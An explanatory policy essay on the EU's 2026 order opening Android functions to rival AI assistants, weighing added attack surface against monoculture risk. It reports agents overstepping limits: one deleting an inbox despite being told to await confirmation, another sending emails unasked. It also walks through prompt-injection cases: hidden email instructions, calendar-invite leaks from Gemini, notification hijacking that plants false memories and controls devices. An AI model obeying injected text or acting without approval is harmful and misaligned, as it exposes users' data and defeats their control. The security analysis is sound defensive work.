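# Do interoperability mandates for AI agents multiply the attack surface or distribute risk?

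## What is being opened, and what could go wrong?

An AI assistant, or agent, is software built on a language model that reads a user's data and takes actions for the user in other programs. On a phone, the operating system controls how much of this an assistant can do. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe use Android, Google's operating system. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of Android's key functions are open almost exclusively to Gemini, Google's own assistant. On 16 July 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to open those functions to competitors. Such an order is an interoperability mandate, a legal duty on a platform to let competing products use functions that its own products use. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that places duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls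 gatekeepers.

Google and Apple object that each added assistant with deep access gives attackers another way to steal data or manipulate users. But an old worry in computer security is that when everyone depends on a single product, one failure can affect everyone at once.

### A meeting to rearrange

Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday. Bologa (2026) points out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that an assistant handling this may have to read the email, check the calendar and send a reply. A language model cannot do any of this by itself because it only produces text. Developers therefore embed it in software that gives it tools, an arrangement that FDD (2026), a research institute in Washington, described in a public comment on AI agents. Here the tools might be a mailbox search, a calendar lookup and a "send" command. The model writes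 a request for one of them, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step.

Android normally prevents one app from reaching into another like this. It gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the apps apart in what is called a sandbox. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, an app that tries to read another app's data fails by default because it lacks the privileges. Being on the same phone as the mail app therefore does not give an assistant access to the mail app's messages.

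Operating-system permissions are deliberate openings in the sandbox that let an app use restricted data, such as the contact list, or perform restricted actions, such as recording audio. Android grants the minor ones at installation and asks the user to allow or deny the more sensitive ones. It also has signature permissions, which go only to apps signed with the same certificate as the software that defined the permission. A platform can use these to keep a function to itself. A rival assistant can request access to the calendar through an ordinary prompt, but no such prompt lets it open the mail app, read a thread and press "send".

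Under the Commission's order, apps will be able to offer tasks such as "schedule a meeting" to any assistant the user has approved, and Google must include Gmail and Calendar among those apps. If an app doesn't offer a task, an assistant can instead use screen automation, reading the app's screen and simulating taps and typing. This happens in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Android already has a built-in function for this, but Google currently reserves it for its own services.

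### Two kinds of interoperability and three routes to it

"Interoperability" covers arrangements that have little in common. *User in the Middle*, a guide for policymakers from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, divides them in the usual way, into vertical and horizontal. Vertical interoperability connects products at different layers of a system, as when an assistant uses functions of the operating system it runs on. Horizontal interoperability connects products at the same layer, as when two messaging services exchange messages. In the rearranged meeting, the assistant's use of Android is vertical, and the reply then travels horizontally from the user's mail provider to the colleague's.

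The security problems differ too. When two messaging services connect, a message may end up with weaker encryption, so the DMA requires gatekeepers' messaging services to preserve their level of protection when they connect to others. When an assistant connects to an operating system, a program gains power over the rest of one person's phone. The Android decision mandates vertical interoperability, as Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes it, so the long European argument about encrypted messaging has only limited bearing on it.

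A platform can also give outside developers access voluntarily, without a mandate. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who lead Android security and privacy work at Google, say in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that phone makers already build in assistants from AI companies they have vetted, and that tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as ordinary apps inside the sandbox. But a platform or phone maker can also refuse to give a rival access.

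Some developers then take access without consent, which DFRLab calls adversarial interoperability. In 2023 the app Beeper Mini brought Apple's iMessage to Android phones by registering their owners with Apple's servers. Apple shut it out, citing its use of "fake credentials". The financial company Plaid used to ask people for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy the data from the bank's website. These workarounds had real security problems. DFRLab also warns that companies can exploit them by refusing to offer any safe connection and then condemning the unsafe ones as a danger to users.

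Without a mandate, rivals will usually still get some access. Some will strike deals with phone makers, and others will find cruder ways to get access. A fair assessment of mandates therefore compares their risk with the risk from this mix of deals and workarounds.

### How the task could go wrong

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. In the meeting example, those points include the colleague's email, the calendar invitation, the screen where the user taps "allow", and the servers of the company that runs the assistant. A break-in at those servers could lead to exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of a user's data to someone else, even if nobody tricked the AI.

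The email could have come from anyone, and it might contain a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to find recent password-reset messages and forward them to a stranger. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an assistant reads make it act against its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why it can work. Developers join their own instructions and outside content into a single prompt. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and material to work on. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) frames the fault as one of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains but not to redefine the user's task, and the same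 is true of an email's author.

Permissions are little help here. The user allowed the assistant to read and send mail, so the operating system can detect only an approved app using approved powers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning privileged components that an outsider can trick into misusing their privileges. On this view, the flaw may never be fully fixable, and the damage to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct control of the assistant's tools. Whenever the assistant reads someone's text, one proposed rule would reduce its privileges to those of the person who wrote it. Applied strictly, the rule would block both the hidden instruction and the errand, because the colleague has no right to look through the user's calendar either.

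The security firm Miggo found a version of this attack in Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. An attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Gemini could then be led to write summaries of the target's private meetings into a new calendar event, which leaked them without the target having to click on anything. The finding is evidence that the attack was possible, but not that criminals had used it. It concerned Google's own assistant, with no mandate or rival involved, so being built by an outside company is not the only thing that makes assistants vulnerable to such invitations.

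An assistant can also cause harm by manipulating the user, who then does the damaging thing. For example, it might pass on a message, planted by an attacker, saying that the colleague has booked a new room and needs a deposit paid to a certain account. A provider could also manipulate users in milder ways for profit, such as steering lunch meetings towards restaurants that pay it. A sandbox offers no protection in either case, because the user makes the payment or the booking.

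Some harm can occur without an attacker or a dishonest provider. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from the researcher's account, without explicit permission, after the one-word instruction "continue".

### How often, and how much at once

The first argument against the mandate is that every assistant with deep access adds another company, another body of code and another store of private data, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. Apple (2026), in its response to the Commission's draft measures, added that the maker of an operating system has a reason to protect the whole device that the developer of a single app lacks. Kleidermacher and Liderman make much the same argument for Google. Both companies stand to lose from openness, and DFRLab collects examples of firms that cited security to keep competitors out. HP, for instance, blocked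 other makers' ink cartridges on the ground that they could carry viruses. Bologa rightly concludes that a commercial motive is a reason to test a security objection, and that a fair test must be able to find the objection valid.

The opposing argument starts with monoculture, where most users depend on the same product or component and so share its flaws. If Gemini is the only assistant with deep access to Android, an invitation that hijacks it on one phone will probably hijack it on the next, and an attacker can send the same text to millions of people. Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that several systems tend to fail on the same input or at the same time because of a shared cause. Failures among copies of one assistant are almost perfectly correlated. If people used different assistants, some phones might withstand the invitation, and people whose assistant had failed could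 switch to another. This assumes that the assistants really do differ, since five brands built on one underlying model might all be hijacked by the same text.

The Commission justified its order mainly on grounds of competition and choice. The monoculture argument is about a possible side effect of the mandate, not the official reason for it, and that effect could be real whatever the Commission intended.

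The attack-surface argument concerns how often some assistant harms its user, while the monoculture argument concerns how many people a single event hurts, and how badly. Both can be right, because ten assistants could cause more incidents in a year than one would, with each incident reaching far fewer people. The choice between them would then depend partly on whether it is worse for a million people to lose their private mail in one night than for the same million to lose it over ten years. It may be, since fraud teams and repair engineers can handle a steady stream of small incidents but may not cope with a very large one. But frequent small incidents can also add up to more harm in total.

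This division has exceptions. Apple also warns of failures that cascade across connected apps and agents, which is a claim about the size of the harm. The Android functions that Google must open could become shared components, so a flaw in one would expose every assistant that relies on it. On the other hand, competition might make harm less frequent. Bologa notes that a rival could process data on the phone or collect less of it, and users who distrust their current provider could switch.

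### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

The Android measures are not yet in operation, so nobody can count incidents under them. Google has until 1 August 2027 to put most of them in place, and users will start to benefit in July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The date could slip or the terms could change, because Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert.

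Laboratory tests fill only some of the gap. In one cyber evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents on the live internet. But the testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and Bologa rightly declines to infer how an ordinary phone assistant would behave. A test can show that an attack works, but only wide use can show how many criminals will attempt it, how many people will tap "allow" for the wrong app and how fast providers will repair their mistakes.

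Older openings have left such records. Regulators forced banks to let licensed outside firms into their customers' accounts. Browser makers chose to let outside developers write extensions that can read and change web pages. Android's accessibility service, made for users with disabilities, lets one app read and operate others, and developers have also used it for very different purposes. None of these systems was built around a language model that might follow an instruction in an email, so their records are a better guide to what happens when more companies gain access than to how often prompt injection will succeed.

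## What does the EU's Android decision require?

The Android decision rests on an existing duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA, which applies to gatekeepers that the Commission has designated for their operating systems. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None* lists these as Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. Each must let other companies' products work with the same hardware and software features as its own products, effectively and free of charge. If Google's services can read the screen when the user holds down the home button, a rival assistant must be able to read it equally well. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, contrasts this approach with ordinary competition enforcement, which proceeds case by case and can take a decade to produce a remedy.

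The article allows "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system or the gatekeeper's features, provided the gatekeeper justifies them. This is the legal basis on which Google can restrict access. It may be narrow because, according to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission took the view in an earlier decision on Apple that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications.

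Article 6(7) has bound Google since 7 March 2024, but it does not define effective access for an AI assistant. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes the specification proceedings under Article 8(2), through which the Commission can fill such gaps. The Commission opened these proceedings on 27 January 2026. It had to send Google its preliminary findings and draft measures within three months of that date, which it did on 27 April, and to adopt a final version within six months of the same date, after hearing from Google and the public.

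The resulting measures bind Google. But as the European Commission noted when it announced the decision, the proceedings did not examine whether Google had broken the law, so they could not end in a fine. To fine Google for ignoring the measures, the Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance investigation.

### What an assistant will be able to see and do

The European Commission counts 11 Android features in the decision and sorts them into invocation, context, actions and resources. Wolters Kluwer counts 12, apparently because it treats access to Google's own apps as a separate feature.

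Invocation is how the user calls up the assistant. One of its two features is a long press on the home button, or on the navigation handle that replaces it on many phones. The long press now opens Circle to Search, Google's tool for looking up whatever the user circles on the screen. Under the decision, it can instead open a rival's service and send it information about what the user is looking at. In the April draft, that information included screenshots, web addresses and details of the open app, according to Wolters Kluwer.

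The other invocation feature is always-on hotword detection, which lets a user start the assistant by saying "Hey Google". A low-power chip, the digital signal processor, monitors the microphone for one sound pattern and wakes the assistant when it detects it. A rival will be able to register its own wake word, which will work even when the display is off or the phone is in standby. Google must eventually let several assistants use the function at once, so that a user could ask one for directions and another for a shopping list. These chips have little memory, however, and the April draft accepted that a phone's chip might limit how many wake words can run at once.

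The context features determine what an assistant can learn about the user. Apps on Android can store data in a database called AppSearch for other software to search. Until now only the phone's default assistant could search it. Centralised access to app data will let rivals search it too, so an assistant could find a flight number without a separate connection to the travel app. The database holds only data that the app's developer has decided to store on the phone, and both the app and the user must have chosen to share that data with assistants. Assistants therefore do not get access to an app's whole sandbox.

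Context-aware intelligence lets an assistant stay active and offer help before anyone asks. Google's Magic Cue already does this. For example, when someone's partner messages to ask about a flight, the phone can show the flight number from an email. So that rivals can offer the same, they will receive inputs such as the screen's contents and the phone's location. They will also get processing resources to interpret those inputs and a place on the display for their suggestions.

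Ambient data is the continuous stream from the phone's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant can use it to recognise an object in front of the camera or to guide someone through a form on the screen. Rivals will get the same real-time access as Google, under the same conditions for user consent.

Three more features let an assistant act. The first, structured on-device integration, lets it rearrange the Thursday meeting by calling a task in the calendar app directly. Developers declare their apps' tasks through an Android system called App Functions. Google must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available this way. For someone who relies on Google's apps, that covers most correspondence, appointments and documents.

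Screen automation handles apps that declare no suitable task. Android's version, called Computer Control, lets an assistant open a shopping-list app in the background, read the list, then open a supermarket's app and order each item. The Commission describes structured integration as covering only tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, but for screen automation it mentions only the user's consent. This could matter for security because, if the measures follow that description, a shop or messaging service could not keep assistants out just by declining to offer them tasks.

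The remaining action feature, system integration, covers the phone's own controls. An assistant could dim the display, pause music, turn off Bluetooth or switch on "do not disturb".

The resource features will let rivals use the phone's computing power. Rivals will be able to call the AI models that Google already installs on Android phones, including Gemini Nano, with the same performance as Google's services. These models can summarise text, proofread it and recognise speech without sending anything to a server. Rivals will also be able to install their own models on the phone and share them with other apps. Background execution will let their assistants keep working when the screen is off, under the same rules as Google's apps.

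All of this affects where the user's data goes, though it doesn't give an assistant access to more of it. An assistant that runs well on the phone has less need to copy private messages to its provider's servers. But if many rival assistants use Gemini Nano, they will share any weaknesses it has.

Google must provide all 11 features to rivals on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, without cumbersome settings and without requiring users to make the rival their default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services, so the required access will grow as Gemini's does.

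### Which features Google may restrict

The Commission accepts that some of these features are sensitive enough to justify limiting who can use them. For five restricted features, Google may require assistants to be certified first. The other six have no such requirement.

| Group | Open without certification | Restricted features |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button; always-on hotword detection | None |
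| Context | Ambient data | Centralised access to app data; context-aware intelligence |
| Actions | None | Structured on-device integration; screen automation; system integration |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; rivals' own on-device models; background execution | None |

All three action features are restricted. If Google uses its power to require certification, an uncertified app cannot use them to send an email or place an order. Wolters Kluwer observes that the restricted features are almost exactly those most valuable to a competitor, since they let an assistant perceive and act. That overlap is hard to avoid, because the abilities that make an assistant more useful also let someone who hijacks it do more damage.

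The restrictions on what an assistant can see are looser. Ambient data includes the screen, which shows whatever the user opens, including private messages and password-reset emails. An app with access to this stream and an internet connection could send such material to an attacker without using any action feature. Certification therefore protects better against unwanted actions than against exfiltration.

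Other safeguards still apply to ambient data. The user has to consent, and Google can adopt integrity measures if it can justify them. The European Commission also points to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. But these laws mostly let authorities act against a company after it has released a product, whereas certification can prevent a badly secured assistant from accessing a feature at all.

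### How an assistant gets certified

Google drafts the certification terms and must consult the Commission and outside companies on the draft before publishing the final version. The terms must be objective, non-discriminatory and concerned with privacy, security and integrity. Google may not add commercial requirements.

According to Wolters Kluwer, paragraph 125 of the measures lets Google set conditions for both the assistant and its developer. The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include indirect prompt injection. The developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking how well its assistant resists them.

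The condition on reasoning limits this route to AI assistants and has little to do with safety. Paragraph 137 provides a separate process for other services. The safety conditions are broad, and Google will have to turn them into tests.

A developer then applies, and either Google or an independent certifier assesses the assistant. Google decides which certifiers to approve (paragraph 134). The assessment must be complete within four weeks of the application. An assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant" (paragraphs 123 to 126) and can ask users for access to the restricted features.

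Paragraph 131 also allows Google to suspend a qualified assistant temporarily if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Google can also revoke certification, and the developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints. If a certified assistant were attacked, suspension could cut off its access on every phone without waiting for each user to remove it. But Wolters Kluwer objects that the measures do not define how strong the evidence must be, and that Google would be judging its own competitors. It adds that Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, such as Play Protect, have a record of false alarms.

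It is less clear whether users can bypass certification. In explaining the decision, the European Commission promises that users who install an assistant can always choose to give it access to "any of the features". Taken literally, this covers restricted features and uncertified assistants, so users would have a right to bypass certification for a service they choose. It could also mean only that an assistant needs the user's consent as well as a certificate. Wolters Kluwer's account fits the second reading better, since it mentions no bypass and concludes that a rival cannot match Gemini's most compelling abilities until it is certified.

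If users can bypass certification, an attacker only has to persuade them to approve a malicious assistant, and certification mainly protects users who refuse. If users cannot bypass it, they cannot overrule Google when it rejects an assistant they trust.

### What changed between April and July

The April draft contained no certification scheme. According to Wolters Kluwer, it opened every feature to competitors on equal terms, whatever their product was for. Google could still adopt integrity measures under paragraphs 127 to 131, but it had to apply them to its own services too, make them independently verifiable and notify the Commission at least four weeks in advance. It could not use them to limit an app's purpose. The final text is more permissive on this point, since an app's purpose now helps determine which certification process it goes through.

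Comparing the draft with the final decision suggests which security objections the Commission accepted. Apple's objections to the draft covered audio capture, access to data, actions in apps and the system, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. The Commission conceded the most on actions, where it made all three features subject to certification. It partly conceded on access to data, restricting the app database and context-aware intelligence but leaving ambient data open.

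The Commission conceded much less on audio. ACT, a trade group for app developers, had warned that wake words for outside services would introduce "permanent ambient listening" and increase the risk of unintended data collection. The final decision still lets uncertified apps use wake words. It gives Google an extra year to make several wake words work at once, though the chip's limits could explain that delay just as well as privacy concerns.

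The Commission also dropped one of the draft's 13 features, which would have let any app contribute to and display proactive suggestions. Rivals can still offer their own suggestions through context-aware intelligence, once they have any certification Google requires.

The link between the objections and the changes is an inference. When Wolters Kluwer compared the texts on 22 July, the Commission had published the 32 pages of measures but not its reasoning. In the Apple decision, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper choose which companies benefit from interoperability, so the new scheme was a marked change of approach. Wolters Kluwer's preferred explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from the connected devices in the Apple case.

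The concessions did not satisfy Google. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it complains that the ruling gives outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now carry out. This objection is strongest for ambient data, which has no certification stage, and weaker for the restricted features, where Google can impose its own assessment.

Other changes will make it harder for outsiders to see how Google complies. The draft required Google to supply publishable versions of all five types of progress report. Paragraph 163 of the final text requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for publishable versions of the others.

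The final text also drops some references to application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to call on another. For wake words, the draft required Google to create an API or open existing ones so that developers could register sound models. Paragraph 13 now requires only that developers be able to register them. Google still has a general duty under paragraph 149 to document the relevant APIs. But Wolters Kluwer points out that anyone can test whether a specified API works, while checking for an equal result requires comparing how Gemini and its rivals behave. The Commission will have to do more of that checking itself.

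### The timetable and Google's appeal

The draft would have required most features by 1 January 2027. The final decision allows seven more months, partly to give time for setting up certification. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, and must accept applications from that day. If Google takes the full four weeks allowed for each application, the first certified assistants could be ready at the end of May.

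Most features must arrive with Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. By 1 August 2028, Android 19 must also let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. The Commission plans to monitor the work closely for two years, with regular reports from Google.

Google's court challenge to the decision also covers a separate order on sharing search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google argues that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users. The warning of "irreversible harm" in the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) is about the search data order. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, attributes it to Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director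 of competition, who was talking about the exposure of people's private search queries.

Challenging a Commission decision in the EU's General Court does not automatically suspend it. Unless the court grants interim relief or rules unusually quickly, Google will have to prepare for the 2027 deadlines while its case continues.

### Comparable duties outside the EU

No other major jurisdiction seems to have a detailed order of this kind for AI assistants. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority notified Google of its "strategic market status" in mobile platforms on 22 October 2025 (*SMS Decision Notice*, 2025). That status lets the authority impose rules on Google's conduct, including on interoperability, but does not by itself open Android to rival assistants. Japan's smartphone competition law, fully in force since December 2025, comes closer. It bars Apple and Google from denying other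 companies equivalent use of operating-system functions that their own apps use, with exceptions for purposes such as security. This general duty can benefit assistants, but the law has no list of features like the Commission's. The United States has no federal statute comparable to the DMA. In 2025 a federal court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini, as part of the remedies in a case about its search monopoly. That ruling makes it easier for phone makers to offer a rival assistant but does not require Google to give the rival deep access to Android.

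## Does each added assistant give attackers another way in?

Apple makes the fullest version of the attack-surface argument, although the Android measures do not bind the company. On 13 May 2026, it sent the Commission nearly 40 pages of objections to the April draft, partly because it fears that the same reading of Article 6(7) could later apply to the iPhone. Google's version, by Kleidermacher and Liderman, appeared on 5 August and addresses the final measures.

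### The case against opening Android

Apple starts with the number of companies that can hold a user's data. A private message might now sit in a messaging app and on that app's servers, and Gemini might read it too. If the user adds two rival assistants that can read the screen, two more companies may receive a copy. Apple says such broad access "multiplies the attack surfaces" from which data can leave the phone's protection. It uses the term "double agent" for an app that appears to do its job while leaking data, deliberately or by accident.

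The draft also required Google to let assistants send this data to the cloud for processing and storage. Apple objects that such transfers would hide theft. An ordinary app uploading messages from other apps is normally a sign of a break-in, but if assistants upload messages all day with permission, a stolen batch looks like the rest. Some of this difficulty already exists because Gemini also uses cloud processing, though its uploads go to one company's servers. Many assistants would send data to many legitimate destinations, so a thief's server would stand out less.

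Apple's next objection concerns overlays, which are content that one app displays on top of another. Under the draft, an assistant could receive a screenshot of the open app and then display its own content over it. In Apple's example, a malicious assistant could copy a bank's design from the screenshot, cover the banking app with a false login box and collect the user's password. Criminals already use overlays, and Apple cites a 2022 trojan that used them to target more than 1,000 banking apps. iOS doesn't let one app draw over another, but Android does with the user's permission, so the draft's main addition was to give both the screenshot and the overlay to an app that the user regards as a helper.

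Both companies see weaker incentives among outside developers, and Apple adds that many of them make money by holding users' attention or exploiting their data. It cites a Mozilla study that found discrepancies between the privacy labels and privacy policies of about 80% of the popular Google Play apps it examined. This is fair evidence about developers, but those apps were in Google's own store, so it is also evidence that a platform owner can miss a great deal when supervising apps.

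In *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, Colville (2026), a policy analyst at the Open Markets Institute Europe, says that Google and Apple have an incentive to portray openness as dangerous because their dominance depends on closed platforms. Their own app stores have repeatedly let in spyware, and researchers have found several vulnerabilities in Gemini. Apple allows outside AI systems on Macs but has not explained why phones must be different.

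Colville concedes that a more open system gives bad or negligent actors more opportunities. The disagreement is about how much worse things would get. Colville's main evidence is that desktop systems have let outsiders extend them for decades without a systemic breakdown. But Colville gives no count of incidents, and for most of those decades the software could not take instructions from the text of an email. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which millions of people now connect to their desktops, are a closer parallel, but their record is short and already includes some accidents. In February 2026, according to Apple, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, who had told it to wait for confirmation.

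Twelve outside security specialists signed Google's post, but they endorsed only a call to consult people like themselves and keep protections strong, which is a milder position than Google's. Several work for testing and certification firms, which could gain business from a certification scheme. The post's statistics are less useful. For example, the $442 billion that people lost to scams in one year shows that fraud is common, but not how much fraud rival assistants would add.

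### Can users judge what they are allowing?

Apple has better evidence for its objection to consent. It cites a survey in which 205 people decided what data to let AI agents use. None set appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% allowed too much. When an agent wrongly declared that it needed some piece of data, 78.2% of users believed it and agreed. They relied on the agent to tell them what the task required, which a dishonest agent could exploit.

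The draft made this easier by letting developers explain their data use in their own words and ask for consent inside their own apps. It also told Google to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts". Apple considers such reminders essential when access is continuous. But users who are asked to approve every step may get used to approving everything. Ashwini Rao, who heads the security company Eydle and signed Google's post, points to this danger, known as consent fatigue, which gets worse when an assistant keeps asking during a long task.

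Certification was supposed to reduce this dependence on users. But Google and Bologa both read the final measures as letting users bypass it, and Bologa describes the bypass as an opt-out for a particular service on the user's own device. Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who specialise in talking people through such steps. That worry is reasonable in light of the survey, because the people most likely to use the bypass on a scammer's instructions are also the least likely to notice a warning.

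Google's complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. Kleidermacher and Liderman say these bodies could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google. But Google chooses the certifiers and can suspend an assistant that is causing harm.

A user's consent is also limited because a phone contains other people's private information. Someone who gives an unsafe assistant access to a group chat exposes everyone in it, and an attacker who controls the assistant can message all of them in that person's name. Apple compares relying on individual consent here to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

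Critics also see a legal conflict. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". The R Street Institute's *House of Contradictions* argues that the DMA is on a "collision course" with this duty because it requires Google to expose new interfaces. The conflict is probably milder than that, since a duty to limit attack surfaces still allows interfaces that another law requires. Bologa also notes that the DMA itself requires gatekeepers to comply with cybersecurity law as they open their platforms.

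### Malicious, insecure or deceived

Apple's term "double agent" covers three situations. An assistant's provider may be malicious and want to steal data. It may be honest but insecure, so someone else steals the data from it. Or the provider may be honest and secure, but an attacker manipulates the assistant through indirect prompt injection. A mandate affects each of these risks differently.

Opening Android functions that were reserved for Google's code clearly gives malicious providers more opportunities, because anyone who can persuade a user to install an app and give consent can use them. Google asked the Commission to restrict the six features that are open without certification, including ambient data. According to Bologa, the Commission declined because rivals would get only the access that Google's services already have, though it let Google ask again later. That reasoning works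 for competition but not for security, because criminals could abuse a function that is safe when Google uses it.

Criminals already do many of the things a malicious assistant could do, however, so the increase is smaller than a full list of them would suggest. Apple itself cites a campaign that security researchers documented in 2024, in which disguised Android apps recorded phone calls and the sound around the phone. Other malware misuses Android's accessibility service to read and operate banking apps. All of this malware depends on tricking someone into installing an app and granting it permissions, as a malicious assistant would. The mandate makes the request for those permissions look less suspicious, because an AI assistant has a plausible reason to watch the screen that a torch app lacks.

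The mandate also increases the risk from honest but insecure providers, probably in direct proportion to how many of them people use. Each provider has servers, employees, access keys and suppliers to protect. Small companies probably have fewer people to do this, but large companies can have security flaws too. Apple recounts that in March 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that excessive default permissions in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, let attackers use a compromised model to reach all of a project's data.

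Deception through content is different because Gemini is already vulnerable to it without the mandate. A much older version appeared in 2017, when a Burger King television advert asked "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" and triggered Google's smart speakers in people's homes. The mandate increases the number of assistants that have both this weakness and the power to do damage. Someone who runs three assistants gives an attacker three chances to get a malicious email obeyed. But someone who replaces Gemini with a rival still has only one assistant that can be deceived, and is worse off only if the rival is easier to deceive or can do more harm.

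### Adding an assistant and replacing one

This difference between adding and replacing can be put in numbers. Let p1 be the probability that an attacker harms a user through one assistant within a year, p2 the probability for a second assistant, and so on. The user avoids harm only if every assistant resists. If the assistants fail independently of one another, the probability of at least one harmful attack is:

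1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

Nobody has measured these probabilities for phone assistants, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose Gemini carries a 1% risk of harm each year and the user adds two rivals, one with a risk of 1% and the other 3%. The chance of a year without harm is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.951. The total risk is about 4.9%, nearly five times what it was with Gemini alone.

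| Assistants with access | Illustrative yearly risk of each | Risk of at least one harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini and two rivals | 1%, 1%, 3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini and two rivals that are equally safe | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3.0% |
| A safer rival in place of Gemini | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A less safe rival in place of Gemini | 3% | 3% |
| Three assistants, all much safer than Gemini was | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.9% |

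About three-quarters of the increase from 1% to 4.9% comes from the assistant with the 3% risk, so keeping out the worst assistants matters more than limiting how many there are. The 4.9% figure also assumes that the assistants fail independently. If the same malicious emails tended to deceive all three, their failures would overlap and the total would be lower, but it could not fall below the 3% risk from the weakest assistant alone.

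Adding an assistant can't reduce the total risk if the others stay the same, because it multiplies the chance of a safe year by a number no greater than one. This is the sound part of Apple's argument. The total could still fall if competition pushed every provider to improve, as in the last row, but the improvement would have to be large. For three equally safe assistants to match a single one with a 1% risk, each would need a risk of about 0.33%.

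Replacing an assistant can lower the risk immediately. Switching from an assistant with a 1% risk to one with a 0.5% risk halves it, but someone who wants a fully capable assistant can switch only if a mandate or a private deal makes that possible. The old assistant must also lose its access. If Gemini can still read notifications after the user stops talking to it, it still adds to the risk. The old provider may also keep data it has already collected.

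The average risk depends on how many people add an assistant and how many switch. Suppose 100 users all start with Gemini, at a 1% risk. If 60 change nothing, 20 add an equally safe rival and 20 switch to one with half the risk, the average rises slightly, to 1.1%. If 20 add a rival but 40 switch, leaving 40 who change nothing, the average stays at about 1%. Neither Apple nor Google estimates how many Europeans would do each, although their case depends on it.

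The formula counts harmful attacks but leaves out their severity, which matters for people who already use a rival assistant as an ordinary app. The mandate would let that assistant read and do more, without adding another one, so a successful attack could do them more harm even if attacks succeeded no more often.

### Attacks on Gemini and Copilot

A rival assistant's risk has to be compared with the incumbent's, and researchers keep finding ways to hijack the largest companies' own assistants. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, describes how a stranger could take control of Gemini for Android by sending a message. Google had already strengthened Gemini after the same team attacked it through calendar invitations, but Yair got past the new defences with ordinary notifications from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and SMS.

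The victim did not need to install anything. After the victim asked Gemini to read out their notifications and gave a harmless reply, the attacker could make Gemini operate their smart-home devices or open Zoom and stream video from their phone. The attacker could also make Gemini invent a message from one of the victim's real contacts, without needing to know the contact's name. Someone listening while driving would have little reason to doubt it. Yair also made Gemini store a false memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. Because that memory is tied to the user's Google account, it could also affect Gemini on their tablet or smart speaker.

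SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that it had improved its filters enough to stop the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

Google made the operating system, the assistant and the defences, and a text message could still turn all three against the user. But the case doesn't show that giving rivals the same access would be harmless. Gemini was worth attacking because it could read notifications and act in other apps, and the mandate gives those abilities to more assistants.

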